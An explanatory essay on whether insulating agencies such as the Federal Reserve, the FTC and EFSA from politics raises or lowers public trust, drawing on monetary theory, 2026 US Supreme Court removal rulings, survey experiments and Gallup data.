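# Does insulating an agency from politics raise or lower public trust in it?

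## What insulation and trust mean, and why theory predicts both results

Most democracies leave some public decisions to bodies that elected politicians do not direct from day to day. Central banks set interest rates, courts decide cases, and regulators license medicines or police competition, often under laws that stop a president or minister from dismissing the people in charge just because of how they decide. Political scientists call these bodies non-majoritarian institutions, because they hold public power without being elected. Scholars disagree about how this insulation affects public trust. Some expect people to trust an agency more when it looks impartial and keeps its commitments. Others expect people to resent unelected officials deciding who gains and who loses. The designers of an AGI authority would face the same question. Such an authority, mostly hypothetical so far, would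 be a public body with power to license, supervise or run artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work people do.

### The parts of insulation

Insulation means the legal and practical arrangements that keep elected politicians from directing an agency. These arrangements cover who appoints the agency's heads, how long they serve, on what grounds a politician may dismiss them, who controls the budget, and what the agency may decide without anyone's approval. Two American agencies show how these arrangements combine. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the central bank, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates competition and protects consumers. Most of the details below come from two Supreme Court rulings of June 2026, *Trump v. Cook* (2026) and *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

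| | Federal Reserve Board | FTC, before June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President names seven governors, Senate confirms | President names five commissioners, Senate confirms |
| Term | 14 years, staggered | 7 years |
| Dismissal | Only "for cause" | Only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Budget | Outside congressional control | Congress votes it |
| Power to decide | Governors set monetary policy with representatives of the regional reserve banks | Commissioners issue binding rules, judge cases in-house and sue in federal court |

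An agency can be well insulated in one respect and poorly in another. The FTC had a stricter list of grounds for dismissal than the Fed has, yet it depended on Congress for money. It also matters whom the law insulates an agency from. The majority in *Slaughter* remarked that officials freed from the president often end up more subservient to Congress. For central banks, the freedom to choose the goal (say, 2 per cent inflation) is also distinct from the freedom to choose the instruments for reaching a goal that politicians have set.

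All of this describes formal independence, which is insulation as written in law. Actual independence is how far an agency makes decisions without political direction in practice, and the two can differ widely. DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, give two cases. President Erdogan of Turkey fired three central bank governors in less than two years because they would not follow his views on interest rates. In Hungary, the Orban government publicly attacked the governor to force a resignation, then filled the bank's board with loyalists. A scholar who judged either bank's independence only by its statute could easily miss this interference.

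Perceived independence, or how free of political direction the public believes an agency to be, is also distinct. When Alexander Hamilton proposed a national bank for the United States in 1790, he warned that under public direction, suspicion of political meddling "would continually corrode the vitals of the credit of the Bank". In 2026 the Supreme Court held that the appearance of independence is as much a part of the Fed's design as actual independence. But most people know little about how a central bank works, so there is no reason to assume that their perceptions follow the law. Few people may notice when a legislature rewrites an agency's charter, and a president's public attacks can change what people believe about an agency even if its charter stays the same.

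### Trust, legitimacy and support for independence

Trust is different from perceived legitimacy and support for independence. Trust is a person's belief that an agency is competent and means well. Pollsters usually measure it with a single question, and often report net trust, the share of respondents who trust a body minus the share who do not. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an agency has a right to decide and that people should accept its decisions. A litigant can think a court is wrong, or even biased, and still accept that its judgment is binding. Support for independence is the wish to keep an agency insulated from politics. A person can support independence without trusting the agency if they trust politicians less.

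That last possibility makes some findings easy to misread. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, DiGiuseppe and colleagues told some respondents that the president would gain influence over interest rates if the Fed lost independence. Support for the Fed's independence rose, but this doesn't show that information builds trust in the Fed, because the respondents had learned nothing about its competence or intentions. When the researchers surveyed part of the sample again after the election, Democrats had become more supportive of independence and Republicans less so, which is hard to explain as a change of opinion about the Fed itself. The study measures whether people prefer the Fed or the president to have influence over interest rates. Answers to a question about trust in the Fed could have changed differently, or not at all.

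Trust in the agency also differs from trust in the politicians who created it, though the two may be hard to separate in surveys. People who trust institutions in general tend to trust central banks too, and DiGiuseppe and colleagues warn that respondents who know little about monetary institutions may just be reporting how they feel about the government. In some theories the two rise together, while in others one rises because the other falls, so a study that measures only one is incomplete.

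### The argument from credible commitment

The best-developed case for insulation comes from monetary economics, and its core idea dates back at least to the Revolutionary War. The Continental Congress printed so much money during the war that its currency became nearly worthless. Chief Justice Roberts recounts in *Cook* that Congress then realised it would have to "tie its own hands" and place the power to create money elsewhere. It chartered a bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders.

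The modern version begins with *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which showed that a government can do badly by taking the best available decision at every moment. One of its examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build houses. Once houses stand there, however, the government's best policy is to pay for dams and levees. People would stay away if they were sure the government would refuse, but they can predict that it won't, so they build and the government then protects them. This can happen even when everyone is intelligent and honest and the government is far-sighted, because nothing makes tomorrow's government take account of how its foreseeable behaviour shapes people's choices today.

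Inflation has the same structure. In the model that Kydland and Prescott used, unemployment depends on whether inflation turns out higher than people expected:

u = u* + λ(πᵉ − π)

Here u is unemployment, u* its natural rate, π actual inflation, πᵉ expected inflation and λ a positive constant. Firms and unions set wages and prices in advance, based on πᵉ. If inflation then exceeds πᵉ, labour is cheaper than planned and firms hire more. Inflation that everyone expected creates no extra jobs.

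Now suppose a government dislikes inflation but likes the jobs that surprise inflation brings. It chooses π to minimise

½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where b is the value it places on each point of surprise. By the time it acts, wages are fixed and πᵉ is a given number, so the best choice is the one at which the extra harm from a little more inflation, π, equals the extra benefit, b. The government picks π = b. Take b = 4. The four cases below show its cost for each combination of what the public expects and what the government delivers, in per cent.

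| Public expects | Government delivers | Surprise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 − 16 = −8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 + 16 = 16 |

If the public expects zero inflation, the government does better by delivering 4 per cent (a cost of −8 rather than 0). If the public expects 4, the government still does better by delivering 4, because inflation below what people expect raises unemployment. People can see that the government will deliver 4 whatever they believe, so they expect 4. Inflation is then 4 per cent with no surprise, so output gains nothing and the cost is 8. A binding commitment to zero inflation would have produced the same output at a cost of 0. A promise would not be enough, since the second row shows how much the government gains by breaking one that people believe.

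Insulation is one way to make the commitment binding. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker in the example counts the harm of inflation four times as heavily, the chosen rate falls from 4 per cent to 1, and the total harm, by society's own measure, falls from 8 to ½. But such a banker does less to protect employment when a shock hits the economy. Reputation can partly substitute for formal rules. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found that when the policymaker and the public meet repeatedly, fear of losing credibility holds inflation between the two outcomes, and closer to the bad one the more heavily the policymaker discounts the future. A politician with an election next year presumably discounts it heavily, which is one reason to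 give central bankers long terms. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone later extended the argument to regulation. An investor in a power grid wants to know that the next government will not cut the permitted prices once the grid is built, and an independent regulator provides some assurance that it won't.

The argument is strong, but it supports something narrower than public trust. In the model, a central bank is credible when the people who set wages and prices correctly forecast what it will do. A union negotiator may be quite certain that the bank will hold inflation down and detest it for that reason. Rogoff's version even recommends an official whose preferences differ from the public's, which gives the public little reason to believe that the official means well. Good results may earn a reputation for competence over time, but trust in the European Central Bank fell steeply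 after the 2008 financial crisis even though euro-area inflation was mostly low.

A second limit is that Kydland and Prescott assume everyone agrees on a fixed social objective, so the only problem is how to achieve it. Real monetary policy creates winners and losers. DiGiuseppe and colleagues note that people on fixed incomes have the most to fear from inflation, while others may prefer lower interest rates and a short boom. The model leaves out this conflict, which is what mostly concerns sceptics of insulation.

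### Impartiality, lost control and blame

Insulation can also raise trust through procedure. *Delegating for Trust* (Stiglitz 2018) argues that the US Congress hands lawmaking power to agencies because it lacks voters' trust more than it lacks knowledge. Agencies' expertise, the usual explanation, is not enough, because Congress could hire its own experts or ask agencies for advice and write the rules itself. Voters suspect that special-interest money is behind what legislators do, and legislators have no convincing way to prove otherwise. An agency has to give notice of a proposed rule, respond to comments and state its reasons, and a court can strike the rule down if the reasons are bad. These constraints make the agency's fairness believable. They also spare legislators some suspicion, so delegating serves their electoral interest.

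Stiglitz is clear that the benefit comes from procedural constraints on the agency, not simply from its being separate from the legislature. Insulation doesn't guarantee those constraints, since an insulated agency may decide in secret, and it isn't required for them, since an agency whose head the president can fire tomorrow may still have to give notice and reasons. On this account, insulation helps by making the procedure more believable, because there is less point in submitting comments if a phone call from the president settles the matter. Without the procedure, the theory gives little reason to expect insulation to produce trust. The argument also assumes that people know something about the procedure, or at least pick up a general impression of fairness.

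The opposing theory is that insulation can lower trust by weakening voters' control over officials. In an ordinary ministry, officials answer to a minister or president, who answers to the electorate, so voters who dislike a decision can remove the person at the top. Insulation breaks this chain. The legal scholar David Schoenbrod, whom Stiglitz cites as a critic, argues that when elected lawmakers delegate, the people lose control over the laws that govern them. This need not trouble anybody while the agency does what most people want, but it becomes a grievance when a group loses out and has nobody to vote against. Legitimacy probably suffers first, since the complaint is about the agency's right to decide. Trust may also fall if the losers conclude that officials who need not listen to them do not care about them.

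The remaining mechanism is blame. Politicians who expect a decision to be unpopular have a reason to let someone else make it. Blame shifting occurs if voters then hold the agency responsible instead of the government, so that trust in the agency falls and the politicians are spared. The alternative is blame obfuscation, in which people voice less blame overall because they cannot see who is responsible. Hamilton warned of this second danger in the *Federalist Papers*, the essays written in defence of the US Constitution, when he wrote that divided executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The two have opposite implications for the agency, and researchers have looked for both in newspapers and in experiments.

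How much each mechanism matters depends on whether the decision is distributive and how salient it is. A distributive decision visibly benefits some groups at the expense of others, and salience is how much public attention an issue or decision receives. Setting the safety margin for a bridge cable is a technical decision and seldom salient. Closing schools in an epidemic and raising interest rates until people lose their homes are distributive and salient decisions.

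| Mechanism | Technical decision, little noticed | Salient distributive choice |
|---|---|---|
| Credible commitment | Better results, and some trust in the agency's competence if people notice them | The commitment may hold, but those who pay for it can believe in it and resent it |
| Impartial procedure | A modest gain in trust, since few people are watching | The largest gain, if losers believe that the agency heard them and favoured nobody |
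| Lost means of correction | Little effect, because voters see nothing to correct | Perceived legitimacy falls, and then trust, mostly among the losers |
| Blame | Little blame to move | Blame shifting lowers trust in the agency and protects politicians; obfuscation protects both |

The theories largely agree about technical decisions. Insulation should not lower trust and may raise it, and there is evidence that people prefer experts to politicians in technical fields. The theories disagree about the right-hand column, where the argument from procedure predicts the largest gain in trust and the argument from lost control predicts the largest loss. Both could be right about different people. If the winners admire the agency's impartiality while the losers resent its immunity, average trust would change little. Even a well-run study cannot distinguish the two theories if its respondents judge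 an agency doing routine, useful work.

### Dismissing agency heads in the United States

American law on insulation changed sharply on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided two cases on the dismissal of officials. Chief Justice Roberts wrote both majority opinions, which rely on different halves of the theory.

*Trump v. Slaughter* arose after President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He did not allege inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and told them only that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal at will, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed such protection. The Court relied on a constitutional version of the argument from lost control, that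 officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, so that the president can answer to the people and voters know, in Hamilton's words, "on whom the blame or the punishment" should fall.

The ruling formally covers only the FTC. But dozens of agencies run by multimember boards have similar rules on dismissal, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove their members at will. An American AGI authority that wrote binding rules and enforced them against companies would very likely be in the same position. Congress could still insulate it by forbidding it to act without a quorum, requiring a supermajority vote so that at least one member from the minority party must agree, or setting procedures it must follow, though this would slow the agency somewhat.

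In *Trump v. Cook*, by contrast, the Supreme Court upheld the Fed's protection by five votes to four. In August 2025, Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs to 2038, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board, which she denied. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. The Court cited a tradition of independent central banking dating to the country's founding, and it let courts review whether a president has cause. It set a "substantial threshold" for cause, without fully defining the term, and required notice and a chance to respond before any dismissal. Part of its reasoning concerned actual independence, because knowing that any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal would affect how a governor voted.

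Justice Barrett, dissenting in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, and the dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far. The majority's answer is that the Fed descends from the national banks of 1791 and 1816. A new kind of agency would have trouble pointing to a similar predecessor.

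*Cook* also left open whether Trump has cause to dismiss Lisa Cook. In October 2026 the White House set up a committee to investigate the allegations (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort*, 2026). Its three members are all Trump appointees or advisers. Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already taken and declined the invitation to appear (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The administration has set the hearing for 14 December and threatened to go ahead without her (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026).

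## Experiments that vary how an agency is described

Central banks are usually more insulated than ministries, but they also do different work, hire different people and stay out of most party quarrels. If people trust them more, any of these differences could be the reason. People who already like an agency may also assume that it is independent. A vignette experiment deals with both problems by giving randomly chosen groups different short descriptions of the same agency. Because the assignment is random, groups of a few hundred people should be similar in age, party, general trust in government and unmeasured traits. If one group then rates the agency higher, the difference is due to either the description or chance.

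The standard error shows how much luck can do. Take two groups of n₁ and n₂ people whose ratings have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ (a measure of how widely the answers spread). The standard error of the difference between their averages is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Responses on a seven-point scale often have a standard deviation of about 1.5. With 600 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is then about 0.09 points. The difference has to exceed roughly twice that, or 0.17 points, to be statistically significant by the usual convention, which is that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in twenty (p < 0.05). Many of the effects below are close to this size, so detecting them requires fairly large samples.

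Random assignment cannot make the situation realistic. Respondents read a paragraph or two about an agency they barely know, and they lose nothing if it decides badly. Their ignorance is partly an advantage, because a short text can hardly change a settled opinion, but it makes the results harder to apply to an agency that people have argued about for years. A vignette also gives readers facts that few of them would otherwise learn, such as the rules on firing civil servants. It therefore measures how people would react if they learned about insulation, which may differ a lot from how a law they have never heard of affects their trust. People who read nothing about insulation may also assume the agency is insulated, in which case the experiment understates the effect.

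### Insulated experts, public comments and presidential control

The best experimental evidence in favour of insulation comes from Feinstein's *Legitimizing Agencies* (2024), which analysed the answers of 9,078 Americans who had passed four attention checks. Half had voted for Trump in 2020 and half for Biden. They came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and were younger, richer and better educated than the country as a whole.

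Each person read about one of three decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, banned most loans with annual interest above 36 per cent. The Department of Transportation limited truck drivers to ten hours of work a day. The Environmental Protection Agency let power plants release 10 per cent more pollution to make energy cheaper. Readers rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. Feinstein left "legitimate" undefined so that people would apply their own idea of it.

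The versions differed in how the agency reached its decision. In the version about insulated experts, the law required the agency to hire staff for their training rather than their political views, and protected them from dismissal or punishment for disagreeing with political leaders. These employees wrote the policy and a technical report explaining it. In the version about public participation, the agency had to invite comments, spent months considering them and published its replies. In the version about presidential control, the president chose an agency head who shared his priorities and could fire the head at any time for any reason. The president called for the policy in a speech, and White House aides approved it. A neutral version of similar length explained how agencies publish regulations.

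The table gives the average rating for the neutral version and how much each other version raised or lowered it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Decision | Neutral version | Insulated experts | Public comments | Presidential control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on payday loans | 5.44 | +0.22* | +0.15 | −0.27* |
| Limit on truckers' hours | 5.57 | +0.19* | +0.11 | −0.04 |
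| Looser pollution limits | 3.42 | +0.23* | +0.13 | +0.16 |

Describing an agency's experts as insulated from politics raised perceived legitimacy for all three decisions. Describing public comments may have raised it slightly. Describing presidential control had no consistent effect, and it lowered perceived legitimacy for the payday loan decision.

These effects are small. The gain from insulated experts was between a ninth and a seventh of a standard deviation. The agency's decision mattered far more. People rated the pollution decision about two points below the other two, a gap roughly ten times as large as the effect of insulation. Feinstein also asked whether people supported the decision, and the description of insulated experts made no detectable difference to their answers.

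Feinstein added the longer neutral version in 2023, a year after running the others, so participants were not randomly assigned between it and the three alternatives. The 2022 experiment did include a shorter neutral version, which reported only the decision. The version describing insulated experts scored 0.35, 0.24 and 0.26 points higher than that one. Participants were randomly assigned between these two versions, but the expert version was longer, which might have made the agency look more thorough. Each comparison avoids the other's weakness and both favour insulated experts, so neither flaw is likely to explain the whole result.

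The weak average effect of presidential control hides a partisan split. Trump voters rated the trucking and pollution decisions 0.55 and 0.63 points higher when they read that Trump had directed them, and rated the trucking decision 0.42 points lower when Biden had directed it. Biden voters rated the payday-loan decision 0.38 points lower if Trump had been involved, but Biden's involvement did not significantly raise their ratings. Insulated experts, by contrast, did not significantly lower perceived legitimacy in any combination of voter and president. Feinstein suggests that people may accept limits on their own side's power if their opponents face the same limits. Someone who expects the White House to change parties every few years could reasonably prefer a fairly moderate civil service to policies that swing back and forth.

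Later experiments tested accountability instead of legitimacy. In *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion*, Feinstein (2025) presented more than 5,000 Americans with agencies under different legal arrangements. Some read that the president could appoint the decision-makers, remove them for any reason or review the agency's proposed rules, while others read about a politically insulated agency. Those who read about presidential control were no more likely to see the agency as accountable to people like them. This counts against the argument from lost control, on which the Supreme Court relied in *Slaughter*. A constitutional rule can be right whatever the public thinks of it, but if presidential control made people feel that an agency answered to them, the effect should have appeared here. The result doesn't favour insulation either, since the insulated agency did no better.

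It is hard to tell how much of the 2024 result is due to insulation, because the successful version combined merit hiring, protection from dismissal, policy written by experts and a report giving reasons. Only the protection from dismissal is clearly insulation, though merit hiring is partly so. The report fits Stiglitz's argument about procedure better. The protected people were also ordinary civil servants, whereas commissioners lost their protection in *Slaughter*. Americans could approve of protecting a staff scientist and still want the president to be able to fire a commissioner.

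A check that Feinstein ran on a separate group makes this more puzzling. People who had read the expert version of the trucking vignette agreed only about 0.3 points more than others that the agency had used its expertise. The participation version raised agreement that the public could take part by more than 3 points, and the presidential version raised agreement that the president had influenced the policy by 3.6. Feinstein infers that most people assume agencies use experts anyway, so the true value of expertise is probably larger than the measured one. That may be right, but the gain in legitimacy may instead have come mostly from other parts of the description, such as the protection from dismissal. Feinstein did not ask this group how independent the staff seemed, so the check can't show which explanation is correct.

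### A food agency under pressure from parliament

A European experiment separated independence from expertise and got a less encouraging result. For *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy*, Mazepus and Rimkutė (2026) surveyed 1,519 people in Slovakia and Finland in 2023 about the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives the European Union scientific advice on food risks. Participants read that restaurants increasingly serve aged meat, that EFSA had recommended rules on the temperature, humidity and airflow for storing it, and that the national parliament had then pressed EFSA to change its advice. Half the participants read that EFSA had agreed to adjust its recommendation to suit parliament, and the other half read that it had refused.

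Mazepus and Rimkutė combined each of these two endings with three levels of justification. Some people read no further justification, others read which moulds and bacteria can grow on badly stored meat, and the rest read that the World Health Organization and the food regulators of Japan, New Zealand and Canada had endorsed EFSA's conclusions. Everyone then rated four statements from 1 to 7: that EFSA had assessed the risks in a reasonable way, that their government should accept the recommendation, that they could trust EFSA, and that they would prefer restaurants that followed its advice. Mazepus and Rimkutė averaged the four ratings to measure legitimacy.

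The researchers had predicted that giving in would lower this score and that resisting would raise it, but they found no significant difference (p = 0.41). Participants had noticed the difference between the two descriptions, because those who read that EFSA had resisted rated its advice 0.65 points higher for independence from politicians. That gap is fairly modest, given that the other half had read that EFSA would rewrite its advice to please parliament. Perhaps some readers never believed that the agency was independent, or suspected that a public refusal was political too.

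The experiment was probably large enough to detect a 0.2-point rise in legitimacy, the effect Feinstein found for insulated experts, so a small sample doesn't explain the insignificant result well. The published averages imply a score of about 4.20 when EFSA resisted and 4.25 when it gave in, with a margin of error of roughly 0.13 points on the difference.

The parliamentary attack seems to have done more damage than either response to it. About 250 other people, from another experiment in the same survey, read about EFSA's advice without any political objection. Their average score was 4.64, which was 0.44 points higher than that of people who read that EFSA had resisted. Mazepus and Rimkutė had not preregistered this comparison (publicly committed to it before seeing the data), so it deserves more caution than the main test. Researchers who make enough comparisons are likely to find a striking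 one by chance. But the difference is large, and people were randomly assigned to what they read.

The reason an attack would lower legitimacy is less clear. People may dislike seeing a scientific body drawn into politics. Or they may have taken parliament's objection as evidence that the advice was wrong, which would be reasonable if they knew nothing else about aged meat. If so, the fall in legitimacy reflects doubt about the agency's competence rather than dislike of the conflict.

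Neither justification repaired much of the damage. Citing scientific grounds added 0.08 points, which was not statistically significant. Endorsement by other expert bodies added 0.20 points, or 0.16 of a standard deviation, which was just significant, but not after the researchers controlled for country. Random assignment should spread Finns and Slovaks about evenly across the versions, so an effect that loses significance with this adjustment is fragile.

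The score also rose slightly after participants saw a message expressing care for consumers and their families, for example from 4.32 to 4.49 among people who had read that EFSA resisted pressure and had outside endorsement. But every participant had already answered the same questions once before seeing the message, and no comparison group answered twice without seeing it. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase came from the message rather than from being asked again.

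### Expertise and reputation without a test of independence

The same two researchers had earlier found a clearer benefit from science when no parliament was attacking it. Rimkutė and Mazepus (2025), in *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies*, surveyed 1,476 Dutch people in June 2022 about EFSA's assessment of whether glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, causes cancer. Glyphosate was a more contentious topic than aged meat, and 37 per cent of the sample opposed its use. Two-thirds disagreed that they were very familiar with EFSA and its work.

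Some participants read that EFSA had relied on scientific experts, data of the highest standard and rigorous methods, while others did not. The researchers also described EFSA's reputation for performance, following legal procedure and moral conduct as good or bad, or left it unmentioned. Reading about the scientific grounds increased legitimacy, most of all when the reputation was bad or unmentioned. A bad reputation reduced legitimacy substantially, while a good one made no notable difference. An agency can apparently offset some of the harm from a bad reputation by showing how it reached its conclusion.

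Rimkutė and Mazepus explain the unequal effects of good and bad reputation by negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than equally strong good news. But their good and bad descriptions may not have been equally strong. When asked whether EFSA had an excellent reputation, people who had read nothing on the subject gave an average answer of 4.34. The average was 4.97 among those who read the good description and 2.32 among those who read the bad one. The bad description thus changed beliefs about three times as much, which could by itself explain part of the asymmetry in legitimacy.

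The Dutch result is similarly hard to compare with the later one from Slovakia and Finland. The results may differ because scientific grounds don't help once politicians have attacked an agency, as the later study suggests. But the Dutch description was also stronger, covering experts, data and methods, while the later one mostly listed germs. People in the later study also already knew that EFSA had carried out a scientific assessment. Neither study varied both the presence of an attack and the strength of the science.

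People who deal with regulators for a living also seem to judge them by results. In *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?*, Kappler, Verhoest and colleagues (2024) gave vignettes to 752 politicians, officials, business representatives and others involved in regulation in six countries. Respondents trusted an agency more when it was described as performing well, and whether it was national or European made no difference. The experiment did not vary insulation, but it is some evidence against the objection that vignettes only work on people who know nothing about the subject, because a short description of performance affected the trust of people who deal with regulation in their jobs.

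### At which stage people want experts

People usually judge one agency in a vignette experiment, but in a conjoint experiment they often choose between two options whose features all vary at random. This lets researchers study several features at once and forces people to weigh them against each other. In 2017 the survey company Dalia Research ran a conjoint experiment with 7,357 people in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Italy and Greece. Each person chose which of two ways of making policy on a single issue they preferred.

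The options varied in who designed the policy, who took the final decision and who carried it out. A committee of independent experts, national politicians or EU institutions could fill each role, and a referendum could also settle the final decision, giving 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 possible processes. The effect of a feature is the change in a process's chance of being chosen when that feature changes, averaged over every combination of the other features.

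A policy-making process was 9 percentage points more likely to be chosen when experts, rather than the national government, designed the policy. Having experts carry out the policy, rather than a committee of all the parties in parliament, also added 9 points. Giving experts the final decision made no significant difference compared with a vote in parliament, while a referendum added about 5 points.

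Climate change was the exception, where experts gained 18 points at both the design and implementation stages, and people preferred them to parliament even for the final decision, by 7.5 points. On immigration, same-sex partnerships, the economy and security, experts neither gained nor lost significantly as decision-makers. Only Poles clearly preferred parliament to decide, by 8 points.

This is evidence that Europeans want experts to do much of the work of government and are fairly indifferent about whether experts make the final decision. It is not direct evidence about trust, because a forced choice shows which of two processes people prefer, and someone who distrusts both still has to pick one. The preference for experts appeared among people with low or medium trust in politics, which suggests that it partly reflects dislike of politicians, as support for the Fed's independence can.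 The phrase "independent experts" also combines independence with expertise, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants also weren't told what the experts would decide. If outcomes matter as much as they did in the American vignettes, support could change considerably once people know who will pay for the policy.

### Why the results differ

Insulated experts gained legitimacy in the American vignettes, while EFSA gained none by resisting parliament. Several differences between the experiments could account for this.

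Which politicians are kept out probably matters more than geography, the most obvious explanation. A general European dislike of insulated experts is unlikely to be the reason, because people in seven European countries favoured expert involvement. An American president belongs to one party, and roughly half the electorate voted for somebody else. A national parliament includes most voters' own party, so fewer people have a strong reason to fear it. EFSA is also a European body defying a national one, and some readers may have seen its refusal as foreign interference rather than scientific integrity. In the conjoint experiment, people liked a process less when EU institutions designed the policy or took the decision.

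Slovaks and Finns might react differently to seeing EFSA stand up to parliament. About 30 per cent of Slovaks trusted national institutions and 50 per cent trusted EU ones, while 63 per cent of Finns trusted national institutions and 50 per cent trusted EU ones, so Slovaks would probably be more pleased. If Slovaks reacted positively and Finns negatively, the average effect could be close to zero even though individuals cared a good deal. Testing this properly would require enough respondents from each country, and an experiment designed to find average effects has much less power to find differences between groups.

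The results may also differ because the studies measured different things. Feinstein asked separately about legitimacy and support, and insulation affected only the answers about legitimacy. Mazepus and Rimkutė averaged responses to statements about trust, fair assessment, acceptance of the recommendation and a choice of restaurant. At least one of these, that the government should accept the recommendation, is close to Feinstein's question about support. Insulation could therefore raise perceived legitimacy without making people trust the agency or agree with it. In that case, the two studies would be compatible, and the American result would provide little evidence about trust in the strict sense.

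The experiments also presented independence in very different ways. The American civil servants had legal protection that nobody was challenging. EFSA was in the middle of a dispute, and both versions of its story included the parliamentary attack that seems to have done the harm. Independence then means defying elected representatives, which some people will admire and others will find arrogant. Giving in can look like weakness or like respect for democracy. Insulation as a standing rule might raise legitimacy partly by discouraging such disputes. If so, an experiment that begins with a dispute misses most of the benefit, although it does describe the situation in which an agency most needs insulation.

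But the public may not care much about formal structure. In three survey experiments based on real cases, Americans showed little negative reaction to President Biden's use of acting officials to lead agencies, which avoids the usual Senate confirmation. This is only indirect evidence, because it concerns a check on appointments rather than protection from dismissal. Still, if the benefit of insulation came from a general respect for legal safeguards, we would expect people to object when a president bypasses one.

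The best-supported explanation is that people value expertise, and that insulation appears to raise trust when a description presents the two together. The American version combined them, as did the phrase "independent experts" in the conjoint experiment. Legitimacy rose in the Dutch vignettes, which changed the scientific grounds but not independence, and did not rise in the Slovak and Finnish vignettes, which changed independence separately. Consistent with this, other survey experiments on a national sample of Americans found that the loss of expertise lowered confidence in several agencies, with the weakest effect among Republicans, while changes in an agency's ideological composition had no detectable effect.

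This explanation is incomplete, because scientific grounds barely helped EFSA once parliament had objected. Expertise and insulation may also be hard to separate outside an experiment, since a scientist who can be fired for an unwelcome finding is less useful as an expert. A decisive test would vary legal protection from dismissal, staff qualifications and the presence of a political attack, each at random, and ask separately about trust, legitimacy and support for independence. A conjoint experiment could do this quite easily.

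Limits on payday loans and truckers' hours are distributive choices, since lenders and drivers can lose income from them, but these groups were at most a small part of the sample. Nearly all participants were judging an agency whose decisions concerned other people. Experiments on the Federal Reserve at least involve an institution whose decisions affect respondents' own mortgages and savings. Feinstein also notes that the three agencies were not closely associated with the most divisive cultural issues, and that fair procedure matters less when people evaluate Congress on highly charged ones.

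## Surveys and information experiments on the US Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve is a harder test of whether insulation raises trust than an agency in a vignette, because it is real and presidents have quarrelled with it in public. If insulation raises trust, Americans should have noticed that presidents don't run the Fed and should trust it more for that reason. Researchers can only partly test this with surveys. The rules protecting Fed governors from dismissal stayed the same from 2001 to 2025, so researchers can't compare trust before and after a change in formal independence. But they can check whether trust in the Fed depends on who is president, which it shouldn't if people see the Fed as separate from party politics. They can also tell some people about the Fed's legal protections and see whether their trust changes.

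### Confidence follows the president's party

Each April the polling company Gallup asks about a thousand Americans how much confidence they have in the chair of the Fed "to do or recommend the right thing for the economy". Binder, Couture and Smit (2025), in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve*, analysed 22,869 of these interviews from 2001 to 2023, comparing party supporters with independents of similar age, sex, education and income. Supporters of the president's party were 24 percentage points more likely than independents to have a great deal or a fair amount of confidence, and opposition supporters were 4 points more likely. Among the other traits, a college degree was associated with the largest difference, an increase of 11 points.

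Net trust in the Fed chair was about 39 points higher among supporters of the president's party than among independents, and about 3 points lower among opposition supporters than among independents. Opposition supporters were more likely than independents to express confidence in the chair, but also 6 points more likely to express little or no confidence, because more independents gave no opinion.

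These numbers have an odd consequence for the average. Overall confidence is

c + 0.24p + 0.04o

where c is the confidence of independents, p is the share of the public that supports the president's party, and o is the share that supports the opposition. A change of president swaps p and o. If the parties are the same size, nothing happens to the total. The table works this out for a country with 40 per cent Democrats, 40 per cent Republicans and 20 per cent independents, assuming that 40 per cent of independents have confidence in the chair.

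| | Share of the public | Confident under a Democratic president | Confident under a Republican president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 64% | 44% |
| Republicans | 40% | 44% | 64% |
| Independents | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 51% | 51% |

When a Republican replaces a Democrat as president, at least a fifth of each party's supporters change their minds about the chair, in opposite directions. If the parties are equal in size, the average stays at 51 per cent. If one is larger, the average moves by 0.20 times the difference in size, so a party with 6 points more supporters than its rival would raise the average by only 1.2 points by winning the White House. Anyone who followed only the national average could easily conclude that the Fed was unaffected by party politics.

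The calculation assumes that both parties react equally strongly. Binder and colleagues note that Republicans' trust moves more than Democrats', so the real average probably rises a little under Republican presidents and falls a little under Democratic ones.

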